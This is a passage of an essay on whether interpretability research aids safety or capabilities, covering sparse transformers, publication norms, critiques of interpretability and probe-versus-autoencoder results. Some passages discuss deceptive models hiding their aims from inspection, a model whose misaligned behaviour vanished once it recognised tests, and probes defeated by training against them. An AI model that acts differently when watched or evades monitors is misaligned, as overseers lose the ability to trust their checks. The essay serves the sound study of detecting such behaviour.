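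Another person supported the idea but compared it to building a very safe campfire next to someone else's huge, dangerous bonfire. Safer models may never matter if developers of ordinary models don't slow down. The commenter who made the proposal hoped the methods would become good enough for companies to choose them without worldwide regulation. How much performance the methods sacrifice is therefore crucial.

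OpenAI researchers have measured a very large sacrifice. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace. The team then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they deleted parts of the network until they had the smallest circuit that could still do it.

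These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models that predicted text equally well. The one for quotation marks needed only 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a later part of the network copies that information to the end of the text. The researchers explained three circuits by hand in about a day each, though they had chosen tasks that looked simple.

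Gao and colleagues also used their understanding of a sparse model to predict a mistake. The model tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the signal, and the model did close long nested lists wrongly. Long lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability. This is encouraging for safety, because studying a readable model revealed a weakness in models that are hard to read. But it also means that sparse transformers are not as isolated from mainstream ones as the proposal for unrelated models required, so an insight useful for capabilities could carry over too.

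The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. The team considers it infeasible to build the most advanced models this way, so it hopes to train readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, or to pair a sparse model with a dense one and study a narrow subject such as deception. The later paper *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people could explain a substantial share of the individual non-zero weights in such models, far more than in dense ones.

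Surveys differ in emphasis on how general the performance loss from interpretable designs is. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) reports that interpretable-by-design models typically do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks, while *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites signs in recent designs that transparency need not prevent scaling.

The company Guide Labs has since reported a much smaller penalty. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. They labelled more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text with over 33,000 concepts, and placed a concept module between the main network and its final layer. The score for each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and a remainder,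 so a person can see which concepts raised a token's score and strengthen or weaken them.

The concept module takes up 4% of the model's parameters. Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing power, and found a small performance penalty that stayed constant with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. These are the developer's own results. The comparison with and without the module is better evidence of the module's effect on performance, because Steerling-8B differs from the other open models in more than the concept module.

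Steerling-8B and the sparse transformers also provide different kinds of explanation. Gao and colleagues traced a computation through a sparse transformer connection by connection. Madsen and colleagues can break Steerling-8B's last step exactly into concepts, but this does not show how the main network produced those concepts. Steerling-8B's lower cost may therefore reflect a less complete explanation as well as a better design.

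If readable models do stay nearly as capable as other models, companies have less reason to refuse them. But Casper regards such methods as low-risk because they hold capabilities back, and that reason would then no longer apply. Automated systems might also use these methods. Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviour in more capable models to produce enormous circuits, which people might need automated interpretability to understand, and they hope that sparse circuits will make such automation easier.

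### Applying the rules to four projects

The rules come from people with different worries, so they may favour different work. Four projects can be used to compare them: a probe for deception; a general theory of in-context learning (a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights); the reverse-engineering of modular addition (the clock arithmetic described earlier); and a model trained to explain its own activations in words.

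| What makes work safer | Deception probe | Theory of in-context learning | Modular addition | Self-explaining model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can read it and AI systems can't use it | Safer: the output is one score | Unclear: AI systems can read papers too | Safer: it explains one tiny network | Riskier: any language model can read the text |
| It concerns values, not plans | Unclear: deception can serve many aims | Riskier: it explains an ability | Does not apply | Depends on what people ask about |
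| It is narrow | Safer | Riskier | Safer, unless the methods transfer | Riskier: the method suits many models |
| It gives people control | Depends on how they respond to warnings | Riskier: no control by itself | Riskier: no control by itself | Depends on whether they can fix what they find |
| It doesn't make training cheaper | Safer | Riskier: it may suggest better designs | Safer | Unclear: it may speed up debugging |
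| It is targeted at a safety question | Safer | Riskier | Riskier | Depends on how people use it |
| It costs the model performance | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect on the model under study |

Counting the entries in each column would be a mistake. A narrow project is usually also unlikely to make training cheaper, so those two rows partly measure the same thing. Casper's observation doesn't distinguish between the four projects, because it concerns methods that change how a model works, and all four study existing models.

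The theory of in-context learning ranks worst, and it is the line of work most likely to change how engineers build models. But if Leahy is right that safety requires explaining how a system keeps learning after release, some theory of this kind may be necessary. A researcher who accepts his view could agree with every entry in the column and still want somebody to develop one, perhaps privately.

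The rules disagree most about research on how networks do modular addition. This work is narrow because few people can apply the result elsewhere, but it isn't targeted, because no safety problem depends on how a network adds numbers. It probably won't help capabilities, but Kross's rule about control and the argument for targeted work count against it because it offers little safety benefit in return for whatever risk it carries. A researcher who mainly wants to avoid harm could reasonably choose it, but one who wants to reduce the danger from AI would need to believe that the methods will transfer to larger models, and should then worry about who else will use them.

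The safety of the self-explaining model is harder to judge. Posts on the Effective Altruism Forum have discussed a related tool, the activation oracle, which answers questions about a model's internal states. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* describes it as closer to a learned interface over activations than to an explanation of a mechanism, and warns that an answer can be useful without providing understanding. An engineer might therefore learn less about how to redesign a model from such answers than from a good theory. But an AI system trying to find its own faults could ask thousands of questions and read all the replies. The risk depends heavily on whether a company gives the tool only to its auditors or also to the AI agents that help write its next training program.

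The deception probe does best because it addresses one safety question and reveals little else. But the table describes only the use its inventors intend. If a company later rewards a model for not triggering the probe, the probe may no longer work as a held-out check, and its inventors may have no say in that decision.

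## The case for pursuing and publishing the work openly

Some interpretability researchers accept that their findings could help build stronger models, but think this should rarely change what they study or publish. They expect most projects to do more for safety than for capabilities. They also fear that researchers who try to anticipate every possible misuse will give up work the field needs.

### Neel Nanda's case against worrying about indirect effects

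Hobbhahn and Chan's *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) includes the views of five people in AI safety. Neel Nanda gave the fullest defence of openness. He cared most about which projects researchers choose and what kind of work earns respect. He wanted a large field that values understanding models, and he judged research by what it taught him about them, whether or not it improved them. A field's idea of good work influences what all its researchers start, while a publication rule affects only one finished paper at a time.

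Nanda worried about direct effects on capabilities, such as a paper giving engineers an idea they can use. His example was Anthropic's research on induction heads, the parts of a transformer that detect a repeated pattern and continue it. He worried much less about indirect effects, such as drawing more people into the field or explaining something basic that someone else later builds on. He thought these were too hard to track and that trying to track them would paralyse people.

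Nanda suggested asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. A trick that speeds up training for reasons nobody can explain would be a clear warning sign, but a theory of superposition would not. He thought solving superposition was well worth the side effects on capabilities.

Hobbhahn and Chan warned that a breakthrough on superposition could make transformers cheaper, but added that the danger depends on the form of the solution. A method for rewriting activations as sparse combinations of features would probably help engineers less than an insight that let anyone decode the concepts stored anywhere in a transformer. Indirect effects can also be large even when they are hard to track. If a few findings cause most of the harm, a researcher who ignores indirect effects may be ignoring the ones that matter most.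 Nanda's view is stronger as practical advice, because a worry that applies to every basic finding doesn't help researchers choose between them.

Nanda expected a real understanding of models to help both safety and capabilities, with the two benefits fairly correlated, but to be far better on balance than most capabilities research. He therefore accepted something close to the proportionality that worries Bushnaq, but thought the ratio of safety benefit to capabilities benefit was good enough. He called "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard for a field that needs academics, including some who are excited about making AI more capable.

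He dismissed the worry most strongly for newcomers. Somebody working alone on a first project is unlikely to produce good research, let alone accidentally advance capabilities, so he told beginners to concentrate on learning and finding out whether they enjoy the work. Hobbhahn and Chan gave similar advice. A beginner who drops a project out of caution loses that experience to avoid a risk that was close to zero.

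Another of the five, identified only as Richard, wanted researchers to publish almost all mechanistic work. He suspected that most objections came from a moral rule against contributing to harm rather than an estimate of how much harm the work would do.

### A small field beside a large one

A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post thought the main consideration was that few people work on interpretability and very many work on capabilities, so publishing speeds up interpretability much more in relative terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people work on interpretability and 10,000 on capabilities, and that a paper saves each field five years of one person's work. That is 5% of a year's work for the interpretability field and 0.05% for the capabilities field.

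But anyone can read a published paper, so the benefit may grow with the number of readers. If a paper saves every reader one week in a 50-week working year, interpretability and capabilities research both gain 2%, whatever their sizes. The argument works only if the average interpretability researcher gains more from the paper than the average capabilities researcher does. That is plausible for a better lie detector but much less plausible for a theory of why transformers learn. Hobbhahn and Chan even treat the imbalance between the fields as a reason for caution, because most people who see a widely publicised machine learning paper care more about capabilities than about alignment.

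The field has also grown, from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours.

One participant in the discussion gave another reason to expect little harm. Making training more effective is hard, and many people are trying, so someone who isn't trying probably won't do it by accident. The participant agreed that physicists should withhold a result when they have a specific reason to think it could lead to a bomb, but thought withholding physics in general on a vague suspicion would achieve almost nothing. Another participant replied that the scientists who studied nuclear fission weren't working on weapons either.

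The more worried of the two then guessed that publication norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10%, which might move the chance of human extinction by 0.1% to 1%, but gave no calculation for either figure. The other agreed that norms could substantially affect capabilities, but expected them to substantially affect interpretability too, and thought the proposed norms would do net harm. For example, norms that delayed capabilities by 10% and safety work by 20% would do more harm than good.

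They came close to betting on a related question, whether a survey of good engineers would put any of Chris Olah's interpretability work among the ten most recommended things to read. One thought the odds were about 4 to 1 against. The other would bet on Olah only at odds of 2 to 1, which implies a probability of at least a third. Their estimates were closer than the tone of their argument suggests, and neither had survey data.

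A commenter with students at the University of Melbourne argued for recruiting academics to interpretability because the people who could do it are largely the same people who could do capabilities research, and they will publish something either way. The commenter expected these recruits to drift towards work that is useful for both, but still considered that progress.

Another commenter said that gaining prestige from such recruits would be "drinking from a poisoned well", because people who work on capabilities will give the most credit to research that helps them. If so, rapid recruitment would make it harder to build the culture Nanda wanted. This commenter preferred invitation-only workshops.

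### Tools that improve through use

In a comment on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, 1a3orn argued that people underestimate the harm secrecy does because they think of interpretability as theory. A small group could look for one great insight in private without losing much, but interpretability also produces tools, which get better because people use them. PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, improved because thousands of people complained about it, added options or corrected a line of the documentation. An interpretability package that every PyTorch user had installed could improve in the same way, but one known only to a few dozen trusted researchers would have far fewer people to find its faults.

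1a3orn expected interpretability tools to speed up capabilities. After five years, capabilities might be six months ahead of where they would have been without any such tools, but everyone could look inside their own models fairly easily and would do so. 1a3orn preferred that to slower progress with no interpretability tools.

Gaining six months in five years is a speed-up of 10%, the same size as the guess about publication norms. Both numbers are guesses, but the match shows that people can roughly agree on how much time would be lost to openness and still disagree about whether the work should be open. That depends on what the tools can detect. Losing six months is worthwhile if the tools reliably expose a model that is hiding its aims, but harder to justify if they mostly help engineers find ordinary faults and improve their products.

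However, models may not stay easy to inspect. Hobbhahn and Chan would prefer models that are both efficient and interpretable to models that are only efficient, but they expect engineers to quickly modify the interpretable designs by trial and error until they are less interpretable again.

The risk that interpretability work speeds up capabilities could also grow. Another commenter had been reassured because most advances, apart from larger scale, seemed to come from tinkering with architectures. But tinkering becomes more expensive as models grow, so engineers may start looking for ideas elsewhere, and interpretability is an obvious source.

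Restraint has a drawback if only some people practise it. One reader of Soares's post observed that the researchers most likely to hold back are those who worry about alignment. The fastest progress would then come from teams who share freely and believe that more capable systems will turn out aligned without special effort.

### Speed as a safety measure

Some supporters of openness see delay as the larger danger. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025, Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, but he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. When he wrote the essay, Anthropic had found about 30 million features in a medium-sized model.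 It believed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, so it had probably found at most 3% of them.

Amodei wanted more researchers to work on interpretability and more companies to fund it. He also proposed that governments require AI companies to disclose their safety practices, and that the United States and its allies restrict chip exports to China. He hoped that export controls would give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to get interpretability working before they built truly powerful AI.

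The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* makes the case for speed and recommends federal research funding, agreements between government agencies and interpretability groups, and a preference for interpretable systems in procurement. Its main reason is that people who trust AI will use it more, including in military and intelligence work. Faster progress in interpretability would therefore bring powerful systems into riskier settings sooner. That is good if the tools work, but if they don't, people would be relying on systems that nobody can check, which is close to what Critch and Krueger feared.

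Amodei runs a company that builds some of the most capable models, so he is on both sides of the race. He was frank that Anthropic planned to use interpretability to gain an advantage over its competitors, especially in industries where customers need explanations for decisions, and he told any competitor who disliked this to invest in the field too. These interests don't make his argument wrong, but calling for faster interpretability research costs a company little, while slowing its own models would be expensive. In 2025 he was sceptical that any slowdown was possible, even among companies in democratic countries.

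By September 2026 he was asking the industry for one. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, a Boston 25 News report from that November, also covers an analysis of Anthropic's internal data by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Interpretability research would have to speed up to avoid falling further behind.

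Progress in interpretability has also been uneven. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (September 2026) describes how hopes for sparse autoencoders faded in 2024 and 2025, when different teams mapped the same model and got different results. It adds that the field has begun to feel exciting again, with many techniques instead of one. So Amodei's estimate of 5 to 10 years may be too long or too short, and some of the breakthroughs behind his optimism later disappointed people.

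### What Anthropic has reported since

Along with a forecast, the 2025 essay gave Anthropic's goal of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a more modest goal, due on 1 October that year and recorded in *Previous goals* (2026), its archive of completed and abandoned targets. The company planned to use interpretability in its alignment assessments, which test models for harmful tendencies, and to try to learn something it could not learn from behavioural tests alone. It had high confidence in the rest of the plan but only moderate confidence in the interpretability part, partly because there might not be enough time to apply the techniques to a new model before its release.

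On 19 October 2026 Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of these assessments and that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, included interpretability evidence. The company had tested its assessments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. It then retired the goal while considering which goals would be most effective. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) listed no new interpretability goal on that date.

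Using interpretability in every assessment is real progress, but it is far from reliably detecting most problems, and the October update gave no detection rate. In the difficult hidden-motivation test described earlier, the auditor usually failed to find the kind of problem that Amodei hoped to catch.

Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company said it would need to make faster progress on reducing risks to keep them low. These statements support Amodei's view that interpretability is urgent, but they don't show that publishing everything is the fastest way to improve it. A company could also speed up by hiring more people and telling outsiders less.

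### Publishing in stages

Hobbhahn and Chan reject a single rule for every paper. They prefer researchers to choose an audience for each result, and they list four steps in order of effort and readership:

1. Send a private document to a small circle of trusted people, which usually leaves out newcomers.
2. Post it on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, the public venues where the largest share of readers probably cares about alignment.
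3. Put a paper on a public preprint server, which is the least that academics expect of serious research.
4. Submit it to a major conference, for more prestige and a wider, more mixed readership.

Social media can upset this order. Nanda's work on clock arithmetic spread widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

How widely to share a result depends mainly on how much it helps alignment compared with capabilities, but also on who needs to see it. Hobbhahn and Chan think most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small group of researchers who work on similar topics, and a private document can reach many of them. Wider publication also lets less connected people build on the work, makes the field look credible to funders, and encourages authors to check their results more carefully because strangers will read them.

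Publishing a test for deception can spoil it as a held-out check, because developers may train against it. Future AI systems might also read about how people check them. Hobbhahn and Chan consider both of these reasons to withhold work much less important than the effect on capabilities.

The proposal leaves the decision about publishing to the researcher, who should ask someone more senior when in doubt. This is its weakest part, because senior people disagree. Of the five people consulted, Richard would publish almost everything, Bushnaq wanted confidentiality agreements, and Soares wanted a community closed to the outside world. Whether a junior researcher's result is published could therefore depend on whom they ask.

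Every step toward privacy also has drawbacks. Newcomers can't build on work they have never heard of, and they may spend months repeating it. One commenter warned that outsiders will assume the worst about a field that stops sharing its work, and that potential recruits will stay away if they can't find a community to join. Another imagined a website where authors could choose their readers, perhaps requiring them to make a legal promise not to use the work for capabilities without permission, but couldn't picture it working in practice.

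Nanda and Casper advise against doing work that is too risky to publish. Following that advice would avoid much of this when the risk is visible in advance. But a researcher may start a project that looks harmless and learn only from the result that it would make models much cheaper to train. Nanda conceded that such outcomes are hard to predict and that researchers should think before they publish. Graded publication is most useful in these cases, because by then it is too late to choose another project.

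### Publication decisions inside companies

The major interpretability teams do not seem to have published criteria for deciding which work to release and which to withhold. The closest they come is a promise in the goal that Anthropic retired in October 2026. The company said it would be open about the findings of its alignment assessments, as far as it could while protecting its intellectual property "around the development of model capabilities". The promise covered findings about particular models and did not mention new research methods.

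A company that follows such a rule has two reasons to withhold an insight that makes training cheaper, because the insight could be dangerous if it spread and is also worth money. Outsiders can't tell which reason led the company to withhold it. Many people besides safety researchers may also be able to read what a company withholds. Anthropic shares the unredacted version of its safety roadmap with all its full-time employees, its board, and a trust that helps govern the company.

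Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic called for the smallest possible gap between what leading laboratories know and what the public knows. Two months later, when METR reported on the speed of Anthropic's progress, the company redacted details of what was making its research faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said the information was commercially sensitive and could also show others how to go faster. METR said the redactions limited how precisely it could report the acceleration, and McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder for others to check.

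## The case that weak results and false confidence are the larger risk

Supporters and critics of open publication tend to assume that interpretability research will succeed. Other researchers worry more about wasted effort and misplaced trust if it fails. Either could happen even if the research doesn't make AI more capable.

### Segerie's critique

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made this case in August 2023 in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which began as a response to Nanda's list of 20 ways the field might reduce risk. His main objection was that people can usually reach the same goals more easily by other means. For example, if DeepMind announced it had discovered deception in a language model, he would expect its researchers to have found it mostly by prompting the model. He also thought interpretability mostly explained what people had already discovered by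 watching models behave. Researchers noticed "grokking", in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after memorising its training examples, before anyone looked inside a network to explain it.

Segerie focused mostly on deception, because people usually pursue this research in the hope of detecting it. He cited a scale by Evan Hubinger that sorts interpretability tools into eight levels. Only the top two levels would help against deceptive models, and Segerie judged that the field had reached level two. Even a good tool might find nothing, since a deceptive model need not be planning to deceive when somebody inspects it. Hubinger compared such a model to a factory cleaning robot, which has no plan for what to do in a jungle. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may likewise have no plan to do so, but might still take the chance if it came.

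Some researchers hope to list every feature in a model and look for the dangerous ones, a goal known as enumerative safety. Segerie expects this to fail because danger isn't found in single features. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at recognising guns. The properties that worry him, such as the ability to hack, combine many ordinary parts, and removing those parts would make the model less useful.

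He was no more hopeful about circuits. One well-known circuit explains why the smallest version of GPT-2 completes a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John", but not why those two names were the likely candidates. In another project, researchers revised their account of a two-layer model four times and still recovered only 86% of its performance.

Segerie says that he has been overconfident too. He once spent five hours studying induction heads and came away feeling that he understood much more than he did. He also thinks the field overrates its achievements. In 2023, other researchers found attacks that worked against the leading chatbots, and they did so without interpreting the models' internals. Segerie suspects that the safety community would have been far more excited if interpretability researchers had found them.

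The attention to interpretability also draws recruits away from other work. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme in AI safety, were about interpretability. Segerie wanted more people to work on governance, tests for dangerous capabilities and adversarial attacks. Someone who had helped run the programme replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, so the count is weak evidence of what the participants did next.

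### Replies to Segerie

One commenter thought Segerie reasoned about research the wrong way, because people can rarely foresee what a breakthrough will make possible. The commenter's example was electricity, whose uses nobody could have listed before anyone knew what it was. Segerie answered that this argument would justify almost any research, and that people still have to examine the obstacles to each project. The commenter agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability.

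Hubinger accepted that finding deception with interpretability tools is very hard, but thought the alternatives were even harder. Segerie preferred to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This works only if the model needs to write down its dangerous plans and does so in a form that people can understand. Segerie put the chance that something like this is true at about 60%, while Fabien Roger, who proposed the hypothesis, put it at 20%. The case for interpretability is much stronger if Roger's estimate is right.

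Another commenter, Ryan, agreed with much of the critique but applied it only to mechanistic interpretability, which he thought would have to achieve very ambitious goals to be useful. By his standard, researchers should be able to explain about 90% of what training had put into almost any randomly chosen part of a model. He estimated that fully explaining a model with a trillion parameters would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. A well-known study of curve detectors in an image network had probably explained less than 10% by the same measure. He saw a clearer use for methods that start from a model's overall behaviour and work down.

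Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind did not expect interpretability to beat today's other methods at most tasks, but he valued it as a source of new tools that could strengthen those methods. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a judge. If a tool showed which topics one system represented internally, the other system could challenge more than its opponent's stated arguments. Shah also wanted researchers to try their methods on practical tasks, because people who have misunderstood a model will fail at such tasks.

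Segerie, who posts as Charbel-Raphaël, reviewed his essay around the end of 2024 and said some of its claims were now incorrect. Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, and he thought he had probably been wrong to warn that successful interpretability would greatly advance AI capabilities. But he stood by most of what he had written about false confidence, and he could not name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a realistic task. Weak results therefore ranked higher among his concerns, and stronger AI lower, than when he wrote the essay.

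### Nanda's case for several imperfect tools

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He reasoned that a deceptive AI system can say whatever people want to hear, but its internal computations should be much harder to fake. In 2025 he rejected this argument because it holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. Superposition and the errors in the best available tools prevent confident conclusions even about a model that isn't trying to hide anything.

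He doubts that either approach can make a superintelligent system safe with very high reliability, meaning roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. The one large exception he allows is that AI systems might do enough research to find better methods. Otherwise, he recommends using many imperfect checks together. Developers could edit a model's chain of thought so that it appears to have concluded that nobody is testing it. They could also put the same question to several copies that can't coordinate and look for inconsistencies, or set up tempting situations in which a misaligned model might reveal itself. Interpretability would add evidence that can be wrong in different ways from the results of these tests.

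How much a probe adds to behavioural tests depends on how often the two miss the same models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models and a probe misses 40%. If the two fail independently, 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of deceptive models escape both. If the probe misses every model that fools the behavioural tests, 20% still escape and the probe adds nothing. A company that wrongly assumed independence in the second case would underestimate the share of deceptive models that escape by a factor of 2.5. Researchers would have to try both checks on the same deceptive models to find out which case is closer to the truth.

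### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the kind of practical test that Shah had asked for. They tested whether sparse autoencoders help to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised by a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's safety training. They expected that a classifier built on a few meaningful features would ignore accidental patterns in its training examples and so work better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts.

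The team used Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters. They trained the classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, some with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some harmless prompts looked dangerous, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a harmful question.

The ordinary probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

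Smith and colleagues also trained a probe on the autoencoder's approximation of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This reduced the score by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Researchers who tested the autoencoder only on familiar data would have concluded that it lost almost nothing.

The comparison is slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders. They helped the team notice that only the harmless examples included questions, so a probe might have learned to detect question marks. The team fixed the data before the final comparison, which benefited the ordinary probe. The result also concerns users' intentions, and users cannot control a model's activations. A model that conceals its own aims may be much harder to catch, although Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research in which ordinary probes also beat sparse autoencoders at detecting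 deceptive behaviour.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion across many datasets. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) sometimes beat ordinary methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent improvement. Simple methods were about as good even at finding flaws in the data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team writes that it "really wanted SAEs to win" but was repeatedly misled by promising results, which disappeared each time it tried hard to find a strong, simple method to compare against.

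DeepMind's team, which had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, responded by giving them a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. Nanda later said he had not learned much in the first half of that year, when the team was trying to improve a score for how well an autoencoder reconstructs a model. He still considers the technique good for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but says it works less well than probes and steering when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

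### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025 the team announced a wider change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It now starts with the simplest methods, including prompting and reading the chain of thought, and develops more complicated ones only when those fail. The paper's main example is a test Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it as the model ran, which raised the rate to about 8%.

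This example counts against part of Segerie's argument, because a behavioural test produced the false confidence and researchers who worked with the model's internals exposed it. It also supports him, because sparse autoencoders did no better than a direction computed from a single pair of prompts. The 8% figure is uncertain because steering can have side effects, and DeepMind's team considers it a core difficulty to show that a change in behaviour comes from suppressing the model's awareness of being tested.

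Anthropic tried a more direct test of understanding earlier in 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to investigate. Three teams found it, and the fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data. The three used sparse autoencoders, but also behavioural tests and searches of the training data, so their success can't be credited to interpretability alone. Searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline by itself. An outside auditor without that data would have had to rely more on the model's internals.

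Some researchers think this emphasis on measurable results will eliminate the most valuable work. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter argued that open-ended curiosity drives important science and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would lead to. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements, which could substantially reduce the risk from AI. A long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability wrote that the disappointing results had been entirely foreseeable.

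*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to the comparison with simple baselines. Researchers who study a model's internals have to do extra work that those who only test its behaviour avoid. If both groups compete on the same scores, the projects that survive may be those that improve a score without explaining anything. This is a reasonable concern about how a field chooses its projects, but a weaker defence of a particular safety tool, because a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether the tool catches problems.

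In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, from the same month, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. He argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to tell what is going on. He cites as evidence of progress that circuits are becoming simpler and more rigorously tested, including those in the sparse models described earlier. One commenter asked what a full understanding would make possible apart from debugging. Another disliked appeals to the benefits of something that is probably impossible, but welcomed OpenAI and DeepMind trying different approaches.

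Gao and colleagues at OpenAI call their work on sparse circuits "a very ambitious bet" and say that mechanistic interpretability has so far been less immediately useful than other approaches. They hope that explanations built from the smallest parts of a model will need fewer assumptions and deserve more confidence. DeepMind's team presents complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several, without ruling out success, and wants to judge it by what it allows people to do.

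General arguments also don't show that the bet must fail. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that a program can in principle hide deception undetectably. But engineers can mathematically verify even complicated software, such as versions of the Linux kernel, and some techniques would catch deception in some programs that learn. It is an open question whether people will first face programs whose deception can be detected or programs whose deception can't.

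### Whether readable explanations are reliable

An interpretability tool's explanation may be easy for people to understand but still wrong. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches the computation that produced a model's answer, and *plausible* if it convinces the reader. In the Sydney example, a tool might report that the model agreed because it defers to insistent users. This is plausible because models often defer to such users. A researcher could test whether it is faithful by suppressing the activations that supposedly cause the deference and checking whether the model then answers "Canberra".

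An explanation can be plausible without accurately describing how a network reached its decision. Some tools mark the parts of a photograph that supposedly led to the decision, and *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* cites tests showing that many of these markings are misleading. Some hardly changed when researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers, so they must have reflected the photograph more than anything the network had learned.

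Sparse autoencoders can mislead people in a similar way. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested them on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading designs tested recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Anyone who judged these autoencoders by how well they reconstructed the data would not have known that most of the features were missing.

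Average readability is also a poor guide to how well people understand a model. Smith and colleagues describe an imaginary autoencoder in which most features represent particular pairs of words. These features are easy to explain but rarely active, while a few unreadable features account for nearly all of the model's behavior. The autoencoder would get an excellent average score for interpretability, but people would understand almost nothing about the model. Smith and colleagues recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

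People are also poor at noticing when an explanation should not convince them. In controlled experiments in 2021, Bansal and colleagues gave participants advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. The participants were not professional auditors and the system was not trying to deceive them, so we can't infer from the results how often an auditor would be fooled. But the results show that having a person review explanations is not enough to filter out bad ones.

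Mckernon and Shovelain's preference for tools that humans can read may reduce one danger but increase the risk of false confidence. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* points out that when a natural language autoencoder explains an activation, readers can't trace which part of the activation led to the explanation. A probe produces a single number that explains nothing, but researchers can measure how often the number is wrong. When developers decide whether to release a model, a score with a known error rate can be safer to rely on than a persuasive explanation without one.

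### How testing changes the ranking

If false confidence is the main worry, the safest lines of work are those that researchers have tested on problems with known answers and compared with simple alternatives. Probes and steering do best by this standard when researchers know which concept they are looking for. Sparse autoencoders are safer for suggesting ideas that researchers will check another way than for proving that a model has no dangerous features. Reverse-engineering tiny networks ranks lower here than it does among people who worry about capabilities, because it gives little evidence about whether the same methods would detect a problem in a large model. Research on sparse circuits ranks somewhat higher, because its prediction about nested lists also held in ordinary models.

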